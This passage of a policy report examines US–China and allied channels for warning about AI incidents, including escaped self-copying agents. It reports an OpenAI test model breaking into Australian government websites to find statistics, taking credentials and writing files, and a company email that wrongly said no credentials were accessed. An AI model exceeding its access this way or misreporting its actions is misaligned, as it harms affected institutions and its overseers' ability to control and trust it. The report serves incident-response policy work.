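This message is much less detailed than a company's report to a regulator. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatory companies report the timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, model's involvement, corrective actions and root cause. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days for the first report, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Country A leaves out the root cause because it doesn't know it yet, but adds a list of unknowns and a request for help, which would be less useful to a regulator.

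Some of these fields would help a rival, and the sender has ways to limit that.

| Field | What country B could learn | How country A could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and event | How slowly country A notices an escape | Give the times of the escape and the stop order, but not of each internal alert |
| Systems affected | Which of country B's networks country A can already see into | Name only victims that appear in the agent's own logs |
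| Indicators | How the agent breaks in, which may be a secret method | Send addresses and accounts first; tell country B which product to disconnect, without explaining the flaw |
| What is unknown | Where country A's monitoring is blind | List only the unknowns that country B could help to resolve |
| Steps taken | Which of country A's defences are switched off | Describe steps against the agent, not the state of other systems |
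| Help requested | What country A can't do alone, and where to find a copy of the agent | Ask the hosting company to hold the disks, or ask for the servers to be wiped |

Each omission makes the message less useful or less convincing. Wiping the servers, for example, keeps the agent out of country B's hands but also destroys evidence that would support country A's account. Country A can sensibly be vague about its own defences, since country B needs to know little about them, but it should share much more of anything that helps to find the copies. It should also leave a field blank rather than enter something false, because if country B disproved one entry using its own logs, it would doubt all the others.

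### Four objections

A government could demand concessions in return for joining a warning channel. Karson and Koh acknowledge that China has done this before with such mechanisms, but they argue that neither government will make a channel conditional on concessions if both feel about equally threatened. MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping bargaining out of the talks. Experts would share what they know without expecting anything in return, and export controls would stay in a separate forum. American officials left chip controls out of their September proposal for an alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

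These replies are more useful for setting up a channel than for keeping it open. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which suggests that the wider relationship will affect the talks whatever is on the agenda. Either Beijing or Washington could still stop communicating for unrelated reasons.

**It passes on false information.** A government might lie or repeat an error in good faith. War on the Rocks mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. An official channel could give a similar error more authority. The best protection is to include indicators that the receiver can check. Critics of Beijing also worry that the two governments may use the same words differently, a concern Kimmel takes seriously. "Controllable" AI can mean AI that obeys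 its users or AI that is safe from foreign interference. A notice that lists addresses and times avoids most of this ambiguity, unlike one that announces a "loss of control".

**A warning could help a rival catch up.** RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that this risk is lower for nontechnical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, red lines and experience running a safety institute. Even some of these could help a rival go faster. An incident notice is technical, but it describes one intrusion and reveals little about how to train a model. The disks are the exception, because they may hold a working copy of the agent.

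Help can also go the other way. Xiao points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face.

**A warning channel is useless without domestic reporting.** *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) calls a channel modeled on nuclear ones "pointless" unless governments also regulate AI companies. A government owns its missiles and knows when it launches one, but private companies hold the most advanced AI, and some of this year's hacking became known only because they chose to disclose it. Al-Sayed also fears that messages between states would let developers escape responsibility for their own failures.

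Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, find that both the United States and China lack the necessary information. In the United States, bills that would require AI companies to report safety incidents have stalled in Congress. The federal testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. China's government has far more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the skills to use that power. Lee and Hedlin want mandatory testing rules and independent auditors in the United States, and closer coordination between regulators and technical bodies in China.

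Karson and Koh agree that reporting is weak but would start on the channel anyway, because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. Al-Sayed's own argument partly supports them, since agreeing on a short standard message would force both governments to work out who collects the facts, which could lead to better rules at home. The objection also overlooks that the receiving country can ask questions. If country B finds an intruder and asks about it, country A's officials can question their contractors even if no law required the contractors to report it first. But country B would then usually get the news after the damage has begun.

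### Supporting measures and limits on development

Some further measures would make a warning easier to understand without restricting what anyone builds.

The most basic proposal is for shared definitions. Godek and Elmgren make definitions the first task of their forum, and Karson and Koh would build a standard template from existing schemes, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Exercises would test whether officials interpret the template the same way. Xiao has suggested either joint exercises or parallel ones, in which countries run the same scenario at home and then compare results. Parallel exercises reveal less information to other countries, but only a joint exercise would show whether a duty officer in Beijing can act on a message from Washington.

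The Institute for Security and Technology has also taken the method intelligence services use to watch for early signs of a crisis and adapted it to loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting it in Shanghai and Beijing in April. A shared list of early signs would help both countries recognise an escape, but each would also learn what the other was watching.

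Giving notice of large training runs is the most contentious of these measures. If country B knows that country A is starting a big run, it has less reason to be alarmed by a surge of activity at a data centre. But a rival would also learn from the notice how fast country A is moving, and could use it to identify a project to sabotage. When Ruhl suggested the idea, an American executive order already required companies to tell the US government about such runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government would now need another way to learn of the runs before it could announce them.

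Limits on development, unlike these measures, stop training runs, but they demand much more of both governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips and check how they were being used, because a country that cheated could get far ahead of the others. A warning needs no inspectors because country B can compare it with its own logs.

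The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists an "AI red phone" as the first of five goals for talks with China. It next calls on the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow development. That phrase comes from Chinese state television, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from mere technological competition. An agreed definition would also help with warnings.

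However, tying warnings to limits would give country A one more reason not to report an escape if doing so could oblige it to halt its own projects. Limits also have little political support at present. Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem, and the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told reporters in November that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a similarly pessimistic assessment of the prospects for rebuilding nuclear treaties among three rival powers, and presents modest agreements on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons as more promising.

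MacCarthy and Schonander favour a looser arrangement that the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would adopt safeguards for its own reasons and tell the other about them, without making its restraint depend on the other's. Scher and colleagues would find this far too weak, because they think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until people know how to control it. A warning might come too late to help if nobody could bring the system back under control. That is a reason to negotiate limits as well, but in a separate forum, so that a deadlock there doesn't also disable the line that country A needs at the start of an incident.

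## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these designs includes. In 2024 their leaders agreed in writing to one principle about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they promised a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but published nothing about how the channel would work.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

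The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but they seem to have had different aims. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing apparently saw them, like earlier climate talks, more as a way to steady the whole relationship. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a meeting about military uses of AI, while the Chinese account in 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (2024) mentions technological risks, global governance and support for development. Chinese officials also used the meeting to object to American restrictions on their AI industry.

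The group didn't meet again while Joe Biden was president. But Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary made the same point. Diplomats presumably settled the wording while preparing for the summit. The United States had little to concede, because human control over nuclear use had been its stated policy since 2022.

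The commitment covers only the decision to launch. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI but did not say what that would require. Neither government has to tell the other when an AI system fails, so country A could honour the whole statement without warning country B about its agent. The two governments also cannot check how each other's launch procedures work. Even if an AI system fed false data to the person deciding on a launch, that person would still be in control in the statement's sense.

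The statement is a precedent for two rivals publishing the same limit while their other disputes continue. But it is a poor model for a warning system because, unlike the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, it sets out no steps for either government to take when something goes wrong.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's announcement gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, at first described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. By September, Bessent was also talking about protocols for uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US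 AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

A different kind of failure became public just before the September talks. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report of 18 September about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. In the spring, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to process information about the ship, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it.

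The Huxiu article suggests that this near miss may have led to the incident channel, because the two sides met two days after CNN's report. Neither government has linked the two events, and the timing is weak evidence because the presidents had agreed to talks four months earlier. The episode is more useful as a test of the principle of human control. People made every decision, and one of them caught the error, but aircraft still took off in response to the false report.

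On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but didn't explain how it would work (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry later announced that Bessent and He would lead the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, and that the first session had already taken place (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

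### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its version late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
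| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. Beijing's text still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference probably doesn't matter yet, but it could in a formal agreement, because researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than country A's agent. One sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would solve the problem.

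The lack of a definition of an incident is more serious. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Two days after the Chinese text appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the US president's technology adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A narrow exchange of warnings can work despite this disagreement, but a plan to open the channel to other countries might not.

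The United States and China also agreed in September to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it. The Pentagon gave no details of what they agreed, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* doesn't mention AI among the subjects. If this work stays separate from the AI safety channel, one country's warning could reach a trade negotiator in the other without reaching its cyber command.

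### Shenzhen and the November exchange

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That would suit country A, which needs to say "this agent is ours". It is unclear whether country B could use the channel to ask about an intruder it can't identify.

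Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) carried, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but didn't mention military operations.

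Bessent didn't explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments also haven't defined a "major" operation or described how anyone would check compliance. The 2024 statement was narrower, but both governments published it. If a Chinese weapon now fired without a human order, American officials could cite only Bessent's television interview.

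The presidents' meeting was probably not the "next exchange" promised in the September texts. Five days after the meeting, Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still described the exchange as due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and reported that both sides had confirmed it. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had held or cancelled the session.

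There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. The two governments have probably not finished setting it up, since they have publicised every earlier step, but they could be keeping a working link private, as they do with much of their military contact.

### What would count as an incident

Bessent spoke in September of incidents that threaten national security and in November of "serious" incidents. The published texts contain neither condition. Two analysts suggested more specific triggers to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

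These suggestions give different answers in three cases.

| Case | Access without permission | Serious harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's agent on the first morning | Yes | Not yet | Probably, because it has reached a ministry |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | No | Unclear |
| The false report about the Chinese ship | No | No, because nobody boarded it | Yes |

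Triolo's trigger works best for an escaped agent because officials can apply it before they know the damage. But it would need a limit because, read literally, it covers an American agent that breaks into an American company, and Washington would have little reason to tell Beijing about most of those cases. Huxiu cites a British research centre, CLTR, that counted 306 incidents of AI systems out of control in July, about ten a day. Limiting the trigger to agents that cross from one country into the other would considerably reduce the number of cases it covers.

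The ship incident fits neither of the analysts' triggers, although it may have come closest to starting a fight. American forces almost acted on a chatbot's mistake about the other country's behaviour, and a useful notice would have had to say so. An incident definition that covered only escaped agents and damaged systems would miss this kind of error.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems. Her distinction helps officials choose a response once they know the cause, but the first message has to go out before then, so it should take the same route in both cases.

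Chinese commentators are at least as interested in who applies the definition. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over which government decides that something is a serious threat to national security. Beijing wants the arrangement to be reciprocal and doesn't want Washington to set the threshold alone. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists questions for the November session: which kinds of model behaviour are serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how soon and with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't report.

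The last of these questions goes well beyond what the two sides published in September. A penalty for silence would also apply to a government that hadn't noticed its accident. The deadline could start only when that government found out, but then the other side would have to trust its account of when that was. A lighter rule would require each government to answer a question about a specific intrusion within a fixed time, and country B could see for itself whether country A had complied.

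### Who would handle a message

Bessent and He are politically powerful but not obvious recipients for technical information such as a list of server addresses. He's seat on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, is an advantage, because a message to him would start much closer to Xi than one to a junior official who lacks permission to reply. Neither government has named an office to run the channel day and night. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

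The obvious technical body on the American side is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, while the Treasury leads the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent had recently blamed Commerce for leaving a company off a trade blacklist, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he later played down any disagreement. An ordinary quarrel between departments shouldn't stop an urgent notice. It would help to have a written rule that the first duty officer to receive a notice must pass it to both departments.

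The September agreement also gives companies no role. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, calls the private sector a missing element of the plan. Triolo thinks both governments first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told ThePrint before the September talks that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

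The reporting rules that the channel needs have some support in China. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, suggested that AI could have safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he and other Chinese experts there nonetheless opposed American executives' calls to slow AI development.

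The phrase "its models" leaves unclear which country must report an incident involving a model that anyone can download. Suppose a company in Ohio runs an agent on such a model from China, and the agent escapes into a network in Shanghai. The developer is in China, but only the American company has the logs and can send the stop order. Each government could wait for the other to report, leaving the incident unreported. The duty should fall on the country where the operator is, because that government can find out what happened.

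### Whether the channel could carry an admission

The talks have continued despite a good deal of hostility. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but the two sides met 12 days later. On 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, but Trump and Xi met three days later.

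Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gives a reason to expect this to continue. He argues that an alert system requires the two governments only to accept that they share some weaknesses, not to trust each other first. Agreed contact points and procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can produce. McGuire thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

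Both views are compatible with what has happened so far, because a government risks little by attending a meeting and much more by admitting an accident. The Treasury leads the dialogue for the United States, and with the National Security Council it also directed and wrote the chip rule of 16 November, according to Mint. China's commerce ministry complained on 1 December that the Treasury had imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped, Beijing would have to name the company to the department that punishes Chinese AI companies.

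Details that would help contain an escaped Chinese agent could also support an accusation that its developer trained it on an American model's outputs (distillation). If a copy of the agent on an American server behaved suspiciously like an American model, investigators could use it as evidence. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to send only server addresses and ask the host to wipe the disks.

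An American admission would also carry risks. Xiao writes that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. A formal notice that an agent built on Claude had attacked a Chinese hospital would give Chinese regulators much stronger grounds for a ban. The US government might still send the notice, since it would have little left to hide if the company had already disclosed the incident. OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in the day after discovering it.

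Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its durability depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information. They have published no rules on this. The most useful rule would forbid each side from using a notice, or anything it learns from one, as grounds for sanctions, export controls or a product ban. In the earlier example of a rival, silence led to a loss of 1.2 and a warning to a loss of 1.5, so this rule would make warning the better choice if it reduced the loss from warning by more than a fifth.

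Such a promise would be hard to believe if the same officials handled both the notices and the sanctions. An office without power over trade could receive the message, pass the technical details to network defenders and share the company's name only with those who needed it. This would make the first message less dangerous to send, although investigators could still find the same facts independently, and a government that wanted to impose sanctions could claim that they had.

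The governments could also begin with incidents that are already public. Experts told VOA that an exchange of information about recent incidents would be a good sign in itself. Washington could put the Hugging Face case into a draft notice and ask Chinese officials which parts they would have acted on. That would reveal few secrets and test the wording, the contacts and the translation. It wouldn't test whether either side would admit something the other didn't know.

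The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks between the United States and China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He may stop meeting, and someone else would have to run the AI dialogue.

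## Warning allies and other affected countries

A channel between Washington and Beijing does not carry warnings to the other countries that an AI agent may reach. Australia may be the first country where an AI agent broke into a government website. The agent belonged to OpenAI and came from the United States, Australia's main military ally. The Australian government learned of the break-in almost three months late, from an email to a public mailbox.

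### An American agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it never planned to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company gave it research questions whose answers were supposed to be in published statistics. One was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

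The model had trouble finding the figure on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's national health insurance scheme. It then found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

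The damage was small. The website held totals and no patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had also accessed three other agencies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the date OpenAI told each one.

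| Agency | What the agents did | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare website | Ran commands and took internal files and credentials | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to download survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials built into a public crime map to get system settings and logs | 18 September |
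| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried and failed to get past access controls, and downloaded data that seems to have been public | 24 September |

OpenAI later disclosed a fifth case, in which a model researching wildfires extracted details of a New South Wales parks database that were not meant to be public. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes the case.

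On 24 September Marles told the public that the agents had behaved at the other three agencies as any member of the public might. Four days later OpenAI published its account of the exposed key and the attempts to get past access controls. Two of the three agencies had already heard from OpenAI when Marles spoke, so either the company's messages left out these details or the details hadn't reached him.

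### Who knew what, and when

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline, the source of most of the dates below. Two entries come from Guardian reports. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* relays the report about the meeting on 1 September, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the report about the request on 22 September.

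| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare website | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the break-in while reviewing old test and training runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles and doesn't mention it | No change |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security flaws | Nobody in the Australian government, because the email sits unread |
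| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in their daily check | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | The team starts testing whether the flaw is real | The agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and reports it | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber authority |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator |
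| 22 September | Services Australia asks OpenAI for details, and officials get a technical briefing | No change |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in from New York | Everyone |

The agent got in 83 days before the email was sent. Albanese and most news reports cite 84 days because they count from the US date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. Another 12 days passed before the technical briefing, and Gallagher said the government wasn't confident until then that it knew what the agent had done. Of those 95 days, the break-in went unnoticed for up to 54, OpenAI knew about it but didn't disclose it for about 29, and the Australian government accounted for the last 12.

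Australia lost its 12 days partly because OpenAI's email opened by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability" and explained only in the next paragraph that an OpenAI model had already exploited it. The cybersecurity team checked that the flaw existed, as such teams usually do when they receive a vulnerability report. A message that began "our AI agent broke into your server on 18 June" would have raised different questions, such as what the agent took and whether it had left anything behind. OpenAI also offered a briefing in the email, but nobody accepted for 12 days. The mailbox also attracted hoaxes, as Gallagher acknowledged in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

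The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A team that trusted the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that OpenAI had treated the break-in as a technical matter, and accepted that it should have contacted officials directly (Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*). The first explanation is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's email still contained a serious mistake after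 a month of checking. Kwon sensibly concluded that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

OpenAI deserves some credit for reviewing billions of runs after the attack on Hugging Face, which is how it found the break-in. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. If a health agency in a rich country can miss an intruder for months, fear of discovery may not lead many governments to warn anyone.

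### When a company bypasses its own government

No public account shows that the US government knew about the Australian break-in before Albanese announced it, or that it told the Australian government. The released emails are weak evidence against an early American warning, because the prime minister's office and the cyber coordinator did not hear about the break-in until nine days after OpenAI's message. But a warning between intelligence agencies would probably not appear in papers that a minister for government services releases to parliament.

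OpenAI contacted Services Australia without the US government's help. A company can write to a foreign agency as soon as it finds a problem, without waiting for diplomats to agree on the wording, and its engineers can answer technical questions that no embassy could. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, which is more separate warnings than most foreign ministries could handle.

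Direct warnings from a company have two weaknesses, and both showed up in Australia. No government vouches for the message, so it can look like any other email from a stranger. The company also chooses the recipient, and may notify the owner of the damaged website rather than the officials who would decide whether the country is under attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that the premiers of New South Wales and Victoria said they had heard from Albanese that the incident affected their states' agencies. The Victorian health department had received OpenAI's notice two weeks earlier.

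The email sat unread for 36 hours, which didn't matter much because the break-in was harmless and had ended months before. If the agent had still been copying itself, the number of copies would have doubled three times in those 36 hours at the rate assumed earlier, leaving eight times as many.

A company should therefore send its notice to three places at once: the organisation its agent entered, that country's national cyber authority and its own government. ASD runs a 24-hour telephone hotline, so OpenAI could have notified it with one call. The company's government could then ring its counterpart in the affected country to confirm that the message was real.

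Country A's contractor has less freedom to warn others than OpenAI did. If its agent is a secret government tool, warning a foreign hospital could be a crime for the contractor, so the government has to do it.

### What changed afterwards

Services Australia closed the website, and the government moved its data to more secure systems. Albanese set up a taskforce, led by the prime minister's department, to review whether existing procedures can handle cyber incidents that involve AI and whether anyone broke the law. Information Age reported that the investigation would look at what other systems the agent had affected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that it would also examine why the government had failed to detect the break-in.

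The government is considering a rule that would make companies report cyber incidents involving AI, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would notify Australian authorities within days even without such a rule. A rule could have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay considerably. But it would not apply to a foreign army or intelligence service, and it would not by itself have made anyone read the email sooner.

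OpenAI cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on tasks that use tools. It also promised to notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A group of Australian experts from outside the company is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

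OpenAI's framework for publishing cases of misbehaving models, released on 16 September, puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". This part of its practice still needs care. Delaying *publication* makes sense because announcing a flaw before the owner has fixed it invites other hackers, but that reason doesn't apply to a private warning to the owner.

### Routes that already exist

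A government can use several existing channels to warn its allies, or a small country it has no direct line to. None was designed for an AI system out of control, although some would cover the damage such a system causes.

| Route | Does it cover AI loss of control? | How fast is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence partnerships | In practice, as a cyber threat; no public terms for AI | Hours, between agencies staffed day and night |
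| Computer emergency response teams | Only the intrusions | Hours between well-staffed teams, longer elsewhere |
| Network of AI safety institutes | It studies the risk but has no emergency role | No set time |
| EU cyber incident rules | Only if it causes, or could cause, serious disruption or damage at an organisation they cover | First warning within 24 hours |
| OECD incident work | Yes, as a category to record | Usually after the press has reported the incident |
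| UN directory of cyber contacts | Only as a cyber incident | As fast as the contact replies |

The best-known intelligence partnership, the Five Eyes, consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their cyber agencies already issue joint technical warnings, so a call from Washington to the Australian Signals Directorate about an escaped AI agent would follow a familiar procedure, even though the subject would be unusual. Secrecy is the main drawback. An agency may classify a warning so highly that a hospital's network administrator can't read it, or may prefer to keep quiet about a software flaw that its own hackers use.

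Computer emergency response teams are less secretive. Most countries have a national team, and hundreds of teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide forum where they get to know one another. They mark messages with a colour code that shows how widely the recipient may share them. A team can block a list of servers without knowing whether the intruder is a person or a program, so these teams are the most practical route for country A's technical annex. But they can't reassure a defence minister that the intrusion wasn't an attack, so country A has to send a political message separately.

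The AI safety institutes, by contrast, could explain how an agent behaves and judge whether the sender's account of the escape is plausible, but only if someone consults them. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare case four days after ASD did. Ten governments, including those of Australia, Britain and the United States, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Its members mostly compare methods for testing models.

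Within the European Union, cybersecurity law may be more useful than the AI Act, because the Act's duty to report serious incidents mostly begins after harm has occurred. The NIS2 directive gives hospitals, energy companies, public bodies and many other organisations 24 hours to send a first warning about a significant incident. If the incident concerns other member states, national authorities must inform them without undue delay. But this process starts only if the victim notices the agent, so the Medicare website's operator would still have sent no warning for months.

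The OECD's work is slower still. Its public monitor collects AI incidents largely from news reports, and its common reporting framework gives governments a shared set of headings for describing them. These headings could save time when officials draft a warning, but the OECD doesn't deliver the warning.

The UN's scientific panel on AI and its dialogue on AI governance produce assessments and debate. A contact directory from the UN's older work on cybersecurity is more promising for reaching a country with no direct line. Since 2024, states have been able to list a diplomatic and a technical contact in it, and more than 100 have done so. Country A could look up a small state's contact and send the list of servers the same morning. However, contacts don't have to answer, and some may work only office hours.

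### How well prepared countries are

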